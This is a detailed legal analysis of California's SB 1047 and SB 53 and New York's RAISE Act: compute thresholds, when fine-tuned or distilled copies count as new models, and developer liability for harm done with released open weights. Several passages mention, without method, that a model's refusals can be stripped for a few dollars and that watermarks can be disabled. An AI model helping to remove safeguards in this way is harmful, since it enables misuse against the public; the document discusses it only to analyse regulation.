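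Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and had recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish argued that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would cover a new open-weight model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, but one on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would still be exempt.

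### Who can change the thresholds

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation from January 2027. The June 2024 text gave this power to the new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board with a seat for the open-source community. After the August amendments removed the division, the enrolled text in AGORA gave the power to the existing Government Operations Agency. If the agency did nothing, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. The committee had thought the threshold might also need to rise, because models of that size could prove harmless and reviewing them would waste the regulator's time.

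The agency could not have changed the $100 million figure except to adjust it for inflation each year, which would have severely limited its power to tighten the rule. At $2 per GPU-hour and the speed assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bill would still have exempted every model below that level even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. This was valuable to open-source developers because it guaranteed that no regulator could extend the law to cheap models. The committee acknowledged in June 2024 that cheaper computing might force the Legislature to revisit the cost test.

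Earlier versions of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. In September 2025 legislators replaced that power with a yearly review by the California Department of Technology, which can only advise. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, and must take into account input from academics, industry, government bodies and "the open-source community". It must also weigh how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and follow any federal definition that suits the act's purposes.

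The department may suggest a different kind of test as well as a different number. In June 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, advised that lawmakers should be able to change the measure itself. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP but lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users. A similar approach in California could bring back a version of SB 1047's benchmark test without its worst feature for small developers, which was having to guess whether their models qualified, because a regulator would decide.

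New York's June 2025 text had no procedure for updating its thresholds. Under the amended act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report, starting in January 2028, that includes any recommended changes to the law. The office does not have to consult the open-source community. It can make rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, but it probably could not change the compute and revenue figures by rule because they are in the statute.

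Lowering a threshold or adopting a new test would therefore require new legislation in both states. In SB 53's findings, California's lawmakers wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

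## Fine-tuned versions and who counts as their developer

Few people who work with open weights will ever train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Most download a model and fine-tune it, so they wanted to know whether changing a covered model would bring them under SB 1047. The debate often mixed this up with a separate question, whether the company that first trained a model was responsible for other people's versions of it. Under the enrolled bill, for example, a hobbyist who spent a hundred dollars removing a model's safeguards had no duties, but the original developer had to consider that possibility before publishing the weights.

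### How the dividing line moved

Until June 2024, SB 1047 classed every modified copy of a model as a derivative and excluded only models that were "entirely independently trained." Even if a company had spent more on retraining a downloaded model than the original developer spent on training it, the result would still have been a derivative.

Under Wiener's amendments of 5 June, a copy of a model stopped being a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Amended / Bill* (2024). Mowshowitz called this "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. His reasoning, in a passage quoted in MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, was that below that share, the original developer did most of the work and should bear the consequences.

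Fine-tuners could apply the percentage only if they knew how much compute the original developer had used, which developers often keep secret. The resulting threshold also rose with the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, it would have been 2.5 × 10^26, more than twice the threshold for covering a newly trained model.

By July the drafters had switched to a fixed amount of compute. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the July text as treating a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP as a derivative. Fine-tuners no longer needed the original developer's compute figures, but the clause had no dollar amount, so as prices fell, smaller companies would gradually have been able to afford enough compute to reach the threshold. From 2027 the planned Frontier Model Division could also have changed the definition of a covered model.

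The August amendments dealt with both worries by adding a minimum of $10 million in compute spending. Calvin called the minimum permanent because no agency could change it. It would have risen only with inflation.

Calvin also described a change in whose compute counted. After August, people became developers only if they did the full amount of fine-tuning themselves. A published model may already have gone through an unknown amount of fine-tuning. If the bill had added up everyone's compute, someone who downloaded a version with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP of earlier fine-tuning could have crossed the threshold by adding 2 × 10^24, and would have had no way to know.

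### The enrolled definitions applied

The enrolled bill defined a developer as a person who performs the "initial training" of a covered model. A person could do this by training a model above the main thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. They could also do it by fine-tuning a covered model, or a derivative of one, with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million at average cloud prices. The fine-tuned model then counted as a new covered model, and the fine-tuner had the same duties as any other developer, including the safety protocol and the yearly audit.

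A covered model derivative, in AGORA's copy of the bill, was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to new tools
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

At $2 per GPU-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^18 FLOP costs about $1.39. The floor of $10 million therefore buys

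$10,000,000 ÷ $1.39 × 10^18 ≈ 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP,

while 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs nearly $42 million. The table applies these figures to three fine-tunes of a covered model.

| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Status of the new version | Is the fine-tuner a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $139,000 | Apparently meant to be a derivative, but the fine-tuning clause omits it | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | $13.9 million | Covered model derivative | No |
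| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $69 million | New covered model | Yes |

Almost all fine-tuning by hobbyists, academics and small companies would have been at or below the first row. 10^23 FLOP is enough to train even a model with a trillion weights on about 17 billion more tokens.

The middle row shows that spending $10 million was not enough to make someone a developer, although short summaries of the bill sometimes left that impression. The opening summary in Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes anyone who spends $10 million on fine-tuning as responsible for the result, and the compute threshold appears only in the summaries that follow. At 2024 prices, the new floor did not change who was a developer, since anyone who used 3 × 10^25 FLOP was already spending four times that much. It would protect fine-tuners if the price of a GPU-hour fell below about 48 cents, or if the agency lowered the compute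 threshold far enough, because the $10 million floor would then determine who counted as a developer.

The lower thresholds also applied only to someone who started from a covered model or a derivative of one. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well under 10^26 FLOP, so fine-tuning it could not have met this condition.

Counting each person's compute separately created a loophole. Three companies could each do 2 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning in turn, and none would reach the threshold. Calvin answered that common law standards would stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the provision. The bill also defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the three companies would probably have counted as one developer.

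Much open-weight development is done by strangers who build on each other's published versions, and they are not acting in concert. A chain of ten unconnected groups that each used 7 × 10^24 FLOP would have done 7 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning without any of them becoming a developer. The status of the final model was less clear, because the definition of a developer referred to what one person had done, but the definition of a covered model did not state whose fine-tuning counted. The final model would have been a new covered model with no developer of its own if all the groups' fine-tuning counted, but still a version of the original if only the last group's did.

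### Did the bill leave out cheap fine-tunes?

Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies applies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The original developer's duties concerning derivatives would then extend to the $13.9 million version in the table but not to the $139,000 one. They also would not extend to the kind of fine-tuning that worried the bill's supporters most. Training a trillion-weight model on ten million tokens, which may be plenty to weaken its refusals, takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP and costs about $83.

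This wording appears in both the official enrolled bill and the 22 August text on LegiPlex, so it was not a slip in preparing the final copy. Foley & Lardner's description of the July text includes no dollar amount in this clause, so the problem arose in August, when the drafters added the floor.

They probably copied the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without adjusting it. A fine-tune had to pass both tests, compute and cost, to produce a new covered model. To leave nothing out, the definition of a derivative should have included every fine-tune that failed either test. Instead it required the fine-tune to fail the compute test and pass the cost test, which left half of the possible cases with no category:

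| Fine-tuning compute | Costs more than $10 million | Costs $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 FLOP | New covered model | Neither |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Derivative | Neither |

A fine-tuned model could be neither a derivative nor a new covered model only if computing prices fell below their 2024 level. At 30 cents per GPU-hour, for example, fine-tuning with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8.3 million, and the resulting model would fall into neither category.

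Cheaper computing would also have left the derivative clause with no models to cover. Mowshowitz presumed that 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. If so, no fine-tune could have stayed within the compute limit and still cost more than $10 million. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted a definition that would become useless within a few years. The bill adjusted the $10 million for inflation in its definition of a covered model but not in its definition of a derivative, a smaller mismatch that also suggests haste.

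Commentators at the time seem to have read the clause as the drafters presumably intended. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. The law firm Pillsbury counted any covered model "that has been fine-tuned" as a derivative, and Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. Lawyers at Covington came closest to noticing the problem, on their blog Inside Global Tech in September 2024. They mentioned the $10 million condition for fine-tuned derivatives but gave the compute condition as "at least" 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of the bill's "not exceeding". This turned the definition of a derivative into the test for a new covered model.

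### Whether other clauses closed the gap

Some cheap fine-tunes would have counted as derivatives because they also had a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, as when a downloader fine-tuned a model for $1,000 and gave it access to a web browser. The clause on copies "combined with other software" could have covered many more, since a model's weights do nothing until a program loads them. But if every program that runs a model counted as a combination, almost every fine-tuned copy in use would be a derivative, and the limits in the fine-tuning clause would have no purpose. For that reason, a court might have hesitated to read the clause so broadly.

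A more direct argument is that a model was covered because of its original training. A cheaply fine-tuned copy still contains the results of that training, so a court could have treated it as the same covered model with slightly different weights. The fine-tuner still would not have been a developer, because someone else performed the initial training. However, this reading would have made the category of derivatives largely unnecessary.

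However a court read the definitions, the original developer's most important duties applied to the covered model itself. The developer had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which included all fine-tuning, whatever it cost. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent the covered model from "causing or materially enabling" a critical harm, and could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would do so. If an $83 fine-tune was enough to make a published model useful to someone building a weapon, the Attorney General could argue that the published model had materially enabled the harm, and the missing words in the definition of a derivative would have been a weak defence.

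They could have mattered more for duties after release that referred to derivatives. A company that fine-tuned its model for customers on its own servers might have argued that these versions were not derivatives, so it did not have to report incidents involving them or be able to shut them down. This argument would have helped companies with closed models more than open-weight developers, whose shutdown and incident duties already excluded copies they did not control.

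The veto meant that no court had to interpret this provision, but a court would probably have avoided the literal reading. The bill required courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", and it would be strange to make the original developer answer for expensive modifications but not for cheap ones. However, judges are reluctant to ignore a condition that legislators wrote, particularly in a law with large penalties.

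Three kinds of copies matter for the original developer's liability: unmodified copies, copies changed or fine-tuned below the thresholds, and copies fine-tuned so extensively that they had a new developer. It makes most sense to group cheap fine-tunes with the other small modifications, although the text did not include them there.

### Cumulative compute in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 has no category for derivatives and no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Its compute total includes both the original training and later modifications. The definition of a frontier model in AGORA's copy of the act would therefore, on its own, make nearly every fine-tuned version of a frontier model a frontier model too.

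A fine-tuned model's compute total includes the compute used to train the original, but the definition of a frontier developer keeps this from burdening small fine-tuners. The definition covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on that model to meet the threshold. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP, for about $1.4 million. Its version has a cumulative total of 2.01 × 10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model. The start-up itself has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount, so it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the act.

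SB 53 is more generous to fine-tuners than SB 1047 was. The fine-tune of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier table would have made its author a developer under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the author would need to use more than twice as much computing, which would cost about $139 million. But SB 53 has no dollar floor, so more companies will eventually be able to afford that much as computing gets cheaper.

By contrast, *California SB 53*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, tells companies to list all the foundation models they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate cumulative compute to see whether they meet the threshold. It does not mention that the company itself must have used that much compute. A start-up that followed this checklist would count the original developer's 2 × 10^26 FLOP as its own and conclude that it was a frontier developer.

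The statute's wording supports the narrower reading. If inherited compute counted, the phrase about what "the person has used" would have no effect. Even if the phrase refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and these include the original training run, they only set the amount of compute that the person must have used. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Nelson Mullins's compliance checklist adopts the broader reading without arguing for it, so it is weak evidence of how a court would decide. If the firm were right, a start-up with little revenue would still have only the lighter duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report.

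The answer may differ for a company that is already a frontier developer because of another model. The definition applies to the person rather than to each model, and a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If Google substantially modified the same open-weight model with 10^24 FLOP and released the result, it would seem to need a report, even though the start-up would not.

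The bill amending New York's act uses the same definitions almost word for word, so the start-up would be exempt there too. Hochul's approval memo, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, would let a developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" describe the limits of its knowledge. The amending bill contains no such clause, but it doesn't stop a developer from including that explanation in a report.

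### The distillation clause

Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights, so it raises a different problem from fine-tuning. SB 1047 defined every kind of derivative as "a copy" of a covered model, so a distilled model would not have counted as a derivative. Unless the distilled model's own training passed the main thresholds, neither the person who trained it nor the developer of the larger model would have had duties concerning it as a separate model.

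The original RAISE Act tried to cover such models. Its June 2025 definition of a frontier model included models produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a larger frontier model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. At the prices used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used and less than 4% of the main threshold.

People who train small open-weight models had reason to worry about this clause. Using a stronger model's answers as training data is a cheap and common way to improve a small one. The act defined distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. It did not say how similar the capabilities had to be, or how much of the training data had to come from the larger model. Developers might even distil a model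 unintentionally, since text collected from the web includes answers copied from chatbots. They also could not easily tell whether the larger model was above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, because its developer might not publish either figure.

The consequences for small developers were much milder than the definition suggested, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A lab that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have passed that total only with its seventeenth. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained that the heavier obligations applied only above the compute-cost thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of criteria was easier to misread, because it put the $5 million test alongside the $100 million one without making clear that a developer always had to meet the second.

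The $5 million figure was in a different part of the bill when Gounardes introduced it. In the March 2025 text, any model distilled from a large frontier model was itself a frontier model, whatever it cost. The $5 million appeared in the definition of a large developer, which had to have trained at least one frontier model costing more than that and spent $100 million in total. A company that qualified would have needed a safety protocol even for a distilled model that cost $50,000. The June text exempted such models. This mainly helped the largest companies, since the spending test protected small ones in both versions.

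The amended act has no distillation clause, though the original act's clause may formally have been law for a brief period. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, and she signed the amendment postponing it to 2027 only on 27 March.

Small labs can now train on a frontier model's answers without working out whether the RAISE Act treats the result as a frontier model. The largest companies also gain, because they can train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, keep it private and publish the weights of a much smaller model distilled from it. Neither California nor New York requires a transparency report for the smaller model, though both require a large frontier developer to assess the risks of using the private one internally.

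## Liability for harm done with released weights

Under SB 1047, the developer of an open-weight model might have had to pay for harm that other people did with the model, depending mostly on how careful the developer had been before releasing the weights.

### What a developer had to do before release

Under the enrolled text in AGORA, the developer of a covered model had to assess before release whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards against such harm in place for the model and its derivatives, which included most copies that other people modified, and to make each version's actions traceable to that version as far as reasonably possible. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical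 harm remained.

Early drafts stated the last rule less firmly, telling developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed such a risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), relied on a dictionary definition to conclude that "refrain" arguably only required developers to try their best not to release it. The committee replaced the word with a plain prohibition.

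For as long as a model was in public use, the developer had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year and send the Attorney General a signed statement assessing what critical harms the model and its derivatives might cause, and the risk that following the safety protocol would not prevent them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill from the start, objected in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that open-weight developers would have to declare their own models less secure than closed ones, and that opponents would use the statements against them. The bill did not require that comparison, but an honest open-weight developer could hardly have omitted that users can remove the safeguards.

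In June, the committee also narrowed the duty to make a model's actions traceable. The earlier draft required developers to make harm traceable to the model "and any user responsible", and the committee deleted the reference to users. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, still argued in August that the duty required surveillance. Brooks, who was head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, compared it to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. That comparison suits the earlier draft better, because the enrolled bill required harm to be traceable to the model but not to the user.

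Even watermarking is difficult with open weights. A company that hosts its model can run a program that slightly favours certain words, creating a pattern that a detector can recognise. Anyone who downloads the weights can switch that program off, and fine-tuning can weaken a pattern trained into the weights. The bill allowed for such difficulties by requiring only reasonable care, and only to the extent reasonably possible. Mowshowitz took this to mean that attribution did not have to be perfect. A developer with no reliable method would probably have complied by using the best one available.

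### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Before August 2024, the safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined the phrase only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Opponents still often described it as a demand for proof, which Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed among the main misrepresentations of the bill. The August amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, which Calvin explained as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

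Assurance concerns the result, while care concerns the developer's conduct. A developer that runs every test experts recommend may have taken reasonable care, but it cannot give reasonable assurance if the science of testing is too poor to show what strangers might do with the model. This difference mattered most for open weights, because a developer can vouch for its own work much more easily than for other people's.

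The amendment did less to soften the ban on release, which used neither phrase. A developer still could not publish a model if the remaining doubt about it was serious enough to make the risk unreasonable, no matter how carefully the developer had tested it.

Brookings judged that the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. The August text also gave courts four "relevant but not conclusive" factors to consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The comparison could have hurt an open-weight developer whose rivals all hosted their models, because the rivals' protocols could include monitoring users and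 closing accounts.

Ball had hoped that a good protocol would largely settle the question of liability, which he understood to be Anthropic's proposal. The final text left so much to courts that he feared it would amount to strict liability, especially for open models. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. The text did not impose that standard, since the state had to prove a violation. But if a court decided that publishing the weights was itself careless, thorough testing might not have protected the developer from liability.

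### What "materially enabled" meant

The bill covered harms that a model "caused or materially enabled", but did not define the phrase. Until June 2024, it counted a harm only if the harm would have been "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee thought this test too generous. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker might escape the law because the maker could just as easily have used a knife.

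Calvin's explanation of the August text brought back part of the old test: a developer had not materially enabled the harm if its model was no help and the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Mowshowitz wrote that a developer materially enabled the harm only if the attacker had no other means of causing it. The text does not support that. A hacker who could do the harm in a weekend with the model, or in a year with ten skilled colleagues without it, had other means, but the model clearly made a material difference.

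The definition of critical harm in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had three exclusions:

- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives
- harm done by a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do it
- harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable

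The first exclusion originally applied to any publicly accessible information. In August the drafters narrowed it to information accessible to an ordinary person, so that it would not cover cases where a model combined facts that only specialists could find and understand. Calvin gave the example of a model that pieces together a method for making a biological weapon from obscure virology papers.

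The same exclusion could have broadened over time. A developer could not invoke it by showing that a rival's covered model gave the same instructions, but it could by showing that a public model below the thresholds did. As small models improved, a larger amount of dangerous information would have counted as available elsewhere.

The exclusion for other software would have protected a developer whose model only wrote the menu text for a hacking program. The last exclusion confirmed that a developer was not responsible just because its model was part of the chain of events that led to a harm. It gave open-weight developers no special protection, because it listed "release" among the acts that could materially enable a harm.

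### A $600 million attack

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model that cost just over $100 million in computing power to train. A stranger spends $1,000 on fine-tuning to remove its refusals and make it better at breaking into industrial control systems, then uses it to attack California's electricity network, causing $600 million of damage. The stranger has committed a crime and is liable for the damage but probably cannot pay, which raises the question of whether the developer is also liable.

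For the main civil penalty, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer violated the act and that the violation caused death, injury, harm to property or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The clause did not require a critical harm, although summaries of the bill, including Mowshowitz's, often said it did. In principle, a developer that carelessly released a very dangerous model could have faced the penalty after a $50 million attack, which would have been too small to count as a critical harm. But the developer's duties concerned the risk of critical harm, so an attack that caused one would have been much better evidence that the developer had violated those duties.

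At $600 million, this attack exceeds the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also required the model either to conduct the attack or to provide "precise instructions" for it. If the stranger had used the model only to translate messages between accomplices, the attack would not have met the definition. The Attorney General could then have invoked the clause on "other grave harms" of comparable severity, though a court might have been reluctant to use that clause to get around the limits of the more specific one.

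The developer might also have disputed the amount of damage. Suppose $350 million of it was to equipment and the other $250 million was customers' lost business during the blackout. Choi (2024) explained in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts often reject negligence claims for purely economic losses such as lost profits. If a court had read "damage" this way, the attack would have fallen below the bill's threshold. The bill did not define the word, but this reading would have excluded much of the harm from cyberattacks, which can stop a business without physically damaging anything.

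The state would also have needed evidence that the stranger used this model, perhaps from a seized computer or from the traces that the attribution duty was meant to preserve. The developer could have argued that the instructions were already in public security manuals. That defence would have failed if the model had discovered an unknown flaw. It would have helped little if the model had carried out the attack itself, because the exclusion covered only information.

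The attack alone would not have proved a violation. The Attorney General could have demanded the full safety protocol to see how the developer had tested for later modifications. Brookings reported that someone could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer would therefore have struggled to show reasonable care if it had tested only the version with its refusals intact, but would have had a good defence if it had paid experts to fine-tune the model for hacking and found that it added little to existing tools, even though that assessment turned out to be wrong.

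Causation would have been harder to argue. If the Attorney General complained of weak safeguards, the developer could have replied that $1,000 of fine-tuning would have defeated stronger ones too, so its failure to use them made no difference. Choi noted that such arguments raise difficult questions in negligence cases. This one would also have been risky for an open-weight developer. If no safeguard could have survived, the Attorney General could have argued that releasing the model at all was the violation, and that the stranger would not otherwise have had the weights.

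The developer could also have argued that a stranger's crime was too remote from its own conduct. According to Choi, courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, but developers have a better argument when a third party has retrained a model and it behaves very differently. SB 1047 would have weakened that argument by requiring developers to consider modified versions in advance.

If the state won, the penalty could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for each later one. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The first figure is less than 2% of the damage in this example, because the penalty was based on training cost rather than harm. The bill did not specify whether careless safeguards and a forbidden release would count as a first and a later violation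 if both led to the same attack.

The Attorney General could have sought legal costs and monetary damages, which might have approached the full $600 million. Punitive damages were also possible, but the Civil Code section the bill cited requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The June text had provided damages for "persons aggrieved", but the enrolled bill omitted those words, which left it unclear whose losses the state could claim. Victims themselves could still sue under existing law.

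### Licences that disclaim liability

Open-source licences usually offer software "as is" and deny liability for any damage it causes. Some licences for model weights go further. The Llama 3.1 licence, for example, requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

SB 1047 voided any contract term that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden" liability for a violation of the act. It also voided terms that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products, including standard terms that users could not negotiate. Ball considered broad liability waivers key to the success of open-source software, for lone programmers as well as the largest companies, and saw the bill as a mild attack on them.

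In the example, though, a disclaimer would have been little help even without this clause, because a licence binds only the people who accept it. The electricity company never downloaded the model, so it had not agreed to give up any claim, and neither had the Attorney General.

The clause would have mattered more if the victim had used the model itself. Without it, a utility that downloaded a model to manage its network might have signed away its claim for a disaster caused by a malfunction. The clause could also have protected a business that fine-tuned the model and later faced a demand to reimburse the developer. Because such a business can pay, an indemnity from it is more useful to the developer than one from an anonymous hacker.

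The clause covered only liability for violating SB 1047. Developers could still have disclaimed responsibility for wrong answers, ordinary bugs or lost data, and the licences of models below the thresholds would not have changed. They could probably also have bought insurance, since an insurer does not take on liability in exchange for access to a model.

A related provision covered companies that used their corporate structure to avoid liability, for example by publishing weights through an affiliate with no money. If a company did this purposely and unreasonably, and the structure would keep victims from recovering damages, a court had to hold the affiliated companies jointly liable as far as the law allowed.

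### The raw-materials objection

Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, argued that a developer could run the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified its model and caused harm. In Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, Surman compared this to forbidding people to produce "raw materials that might be used to produce something dangerous". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also called it unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what users do. The California Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

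Ball asked readers to imagine a law in 1984 that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024) that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. On this view, a model has no particular purpose until someone builds something with it, and that person is best able to prevent harm.

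Some of these criticisms described a harsher bill than the one that passed. A developer that had tested its model properly and reasonably concluded the risk was low would not have been liable just because someone modified it. Brooks wrote that developers would have to guarantee no one could misuse a model to cause $500 million in economic losses, and mentioned messaging apps that criminals use for fraud. The bill required no such guarantee, and ordinary fraud by a human using a model would not normally have met its definition of critical harm.

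The comparison with raw materials also leaves out how much a model can contribute. A paper company supplies none of the words its customers write, but a model can supply an attack plan, and its developer can test for that ability before release. A model that contributes as little as paper does is unlikely to have materially enabled the harm.

Supporters of the bill replied that developers already had a duty of care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* cited section 1714(a) of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Brookings therefore thought the bill largely clarified what existing law required of the biggest developers. Choi agreed that courts could hear negligence claims against AI developers without new legislation, and did not think a developer could escape liability by blaming its model's unpredictability.

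Existing law is less settled when a criminal uses a product. Choi noted that people generally have no duty to prevent others from doing harm, with exceptions such as when they have actively increased the danger. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb, holding that the bombers' crime was the legal cause of the harm. A developer could have cited that case, though a court might treat a model that helped plan an attack differently. Negligence law can reach foreseeable misuse, as supporters said, but it did not clearly reach the release of weights.

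Ng also worried that a developer might take precautions that seem reasonable today, and that a prosecutor might persuade a jury years later, when opinions have changed, that they were not. Courts are supposed to judge conduct by what people knew at the time, but this is hard after a disaster. Choi acknowledged that reasonableness works less well as a standard where experts deeply disagree, as they do about publishing powerful models. He suggested that the standard for doctors might suit AI developers better, because it accepts the established practice of any recognised school of thought.

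Others thought negligence was too lenient. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that the creators of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. Strict liability would avoid arguments about hindsight, because how careful the developer had been would no longer matter, but it would be far worse for open-weight developers. Choi pointed out that it encourages precautions only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Nobody yet knows how to do that for weights that anyone can modify.

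### What the bill added to tort law

SB 1047 went beyond ordinary negligence law in several ways:

| Question | Ordinary negligence | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue? | People who suffered harm | The Attorney General as well |
| Could the law act before any harm? | Rarely | Yes, because it banned unreasonably risky releases and allowed injunctions |
| Was the developer responsible for modified versions? | Uncertain, especially after a crime | It had to take reasonable care over them |
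| What would the developer have to pay? | Damages | Damages and civil penalties |
| Could a user waive a claim in advance? | Sometimes | Not for violations of the act |

The Attorney General's power to sue could have made a large difference, because an attack on an electricity network might harm millions of people, most of them too slightly to justify a lawsuit of their own. A state office with lawyers and investigators could bring one case over the whole attack.

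SB 1047 would also have produced much better evidence. In an ordinary lawsuit, victims might struggle to find out what a developer had tested and what it knew. The bill would have required a public safety protocol, detailed test records and yearly audits. The Attorney General could have seen the unredacted protocol and audit reports, and victims could have used the public versions in their own cases. Careful developers could have used the evidence to show what they had done and why it had seemed sufficient.

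Mowshowitz used the overlap with existing law against the bill's critics, arguing that if releasing a model without reasonable care was already unlawful, the bill could not threaten any legitimate business, because lawful releases would remain lawful. This assumes that developers know in advance what a court will consider reasonable. A company that is unsure might publish its weights when a lawsuit seems unlikely, but keep them private when a state official has the power and the documents to sue. Brookings conceded that a court might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, and added that the bill would make open release harder only where existing law did not already impose a similar standard.

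## Would SB 1047 have banned open-weight frontier models in practice?

Critics often called SB 1047 a ban on open models, but they meant different things. Some thought it forbade publishing any model weights, while others thought it forbade publishing models capable of critical harm. Others thought it made publishing so risky that no company would do it, or that it would come to cover ordinary open models as training runs grew. The bill also changed during the debate, so a claim that was fair in February could be wrong by August.

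### Who called it a ban, and which text they meant

Dean Ball made the broadest claim. The week Wiener introduced the bill, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the February text would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". For the models the bill covered, this was nearly right. A developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of its model having or coming close to a hazardous capability, even after others modified it. A developer that could not certify this had to prevent anyone from using the model or its derivatives to cause a critical harm, which a company can try to do only if it hosts the model itself instead of publishing the weights.

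Ball was still making a similar complaint in April, objecting in an email on Marginal Revolution, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), that developers could hardly guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that nobody would misuse a general-purpose tool.

The enrolled bill had neither the perjury clause nor a duty to prevent every misuse. Brooks, who still opposed the bill in late August, conceded that it did not expressly prohibit open technology, but thought this made it more troubling because indirect restrictions attract less scrutiny.

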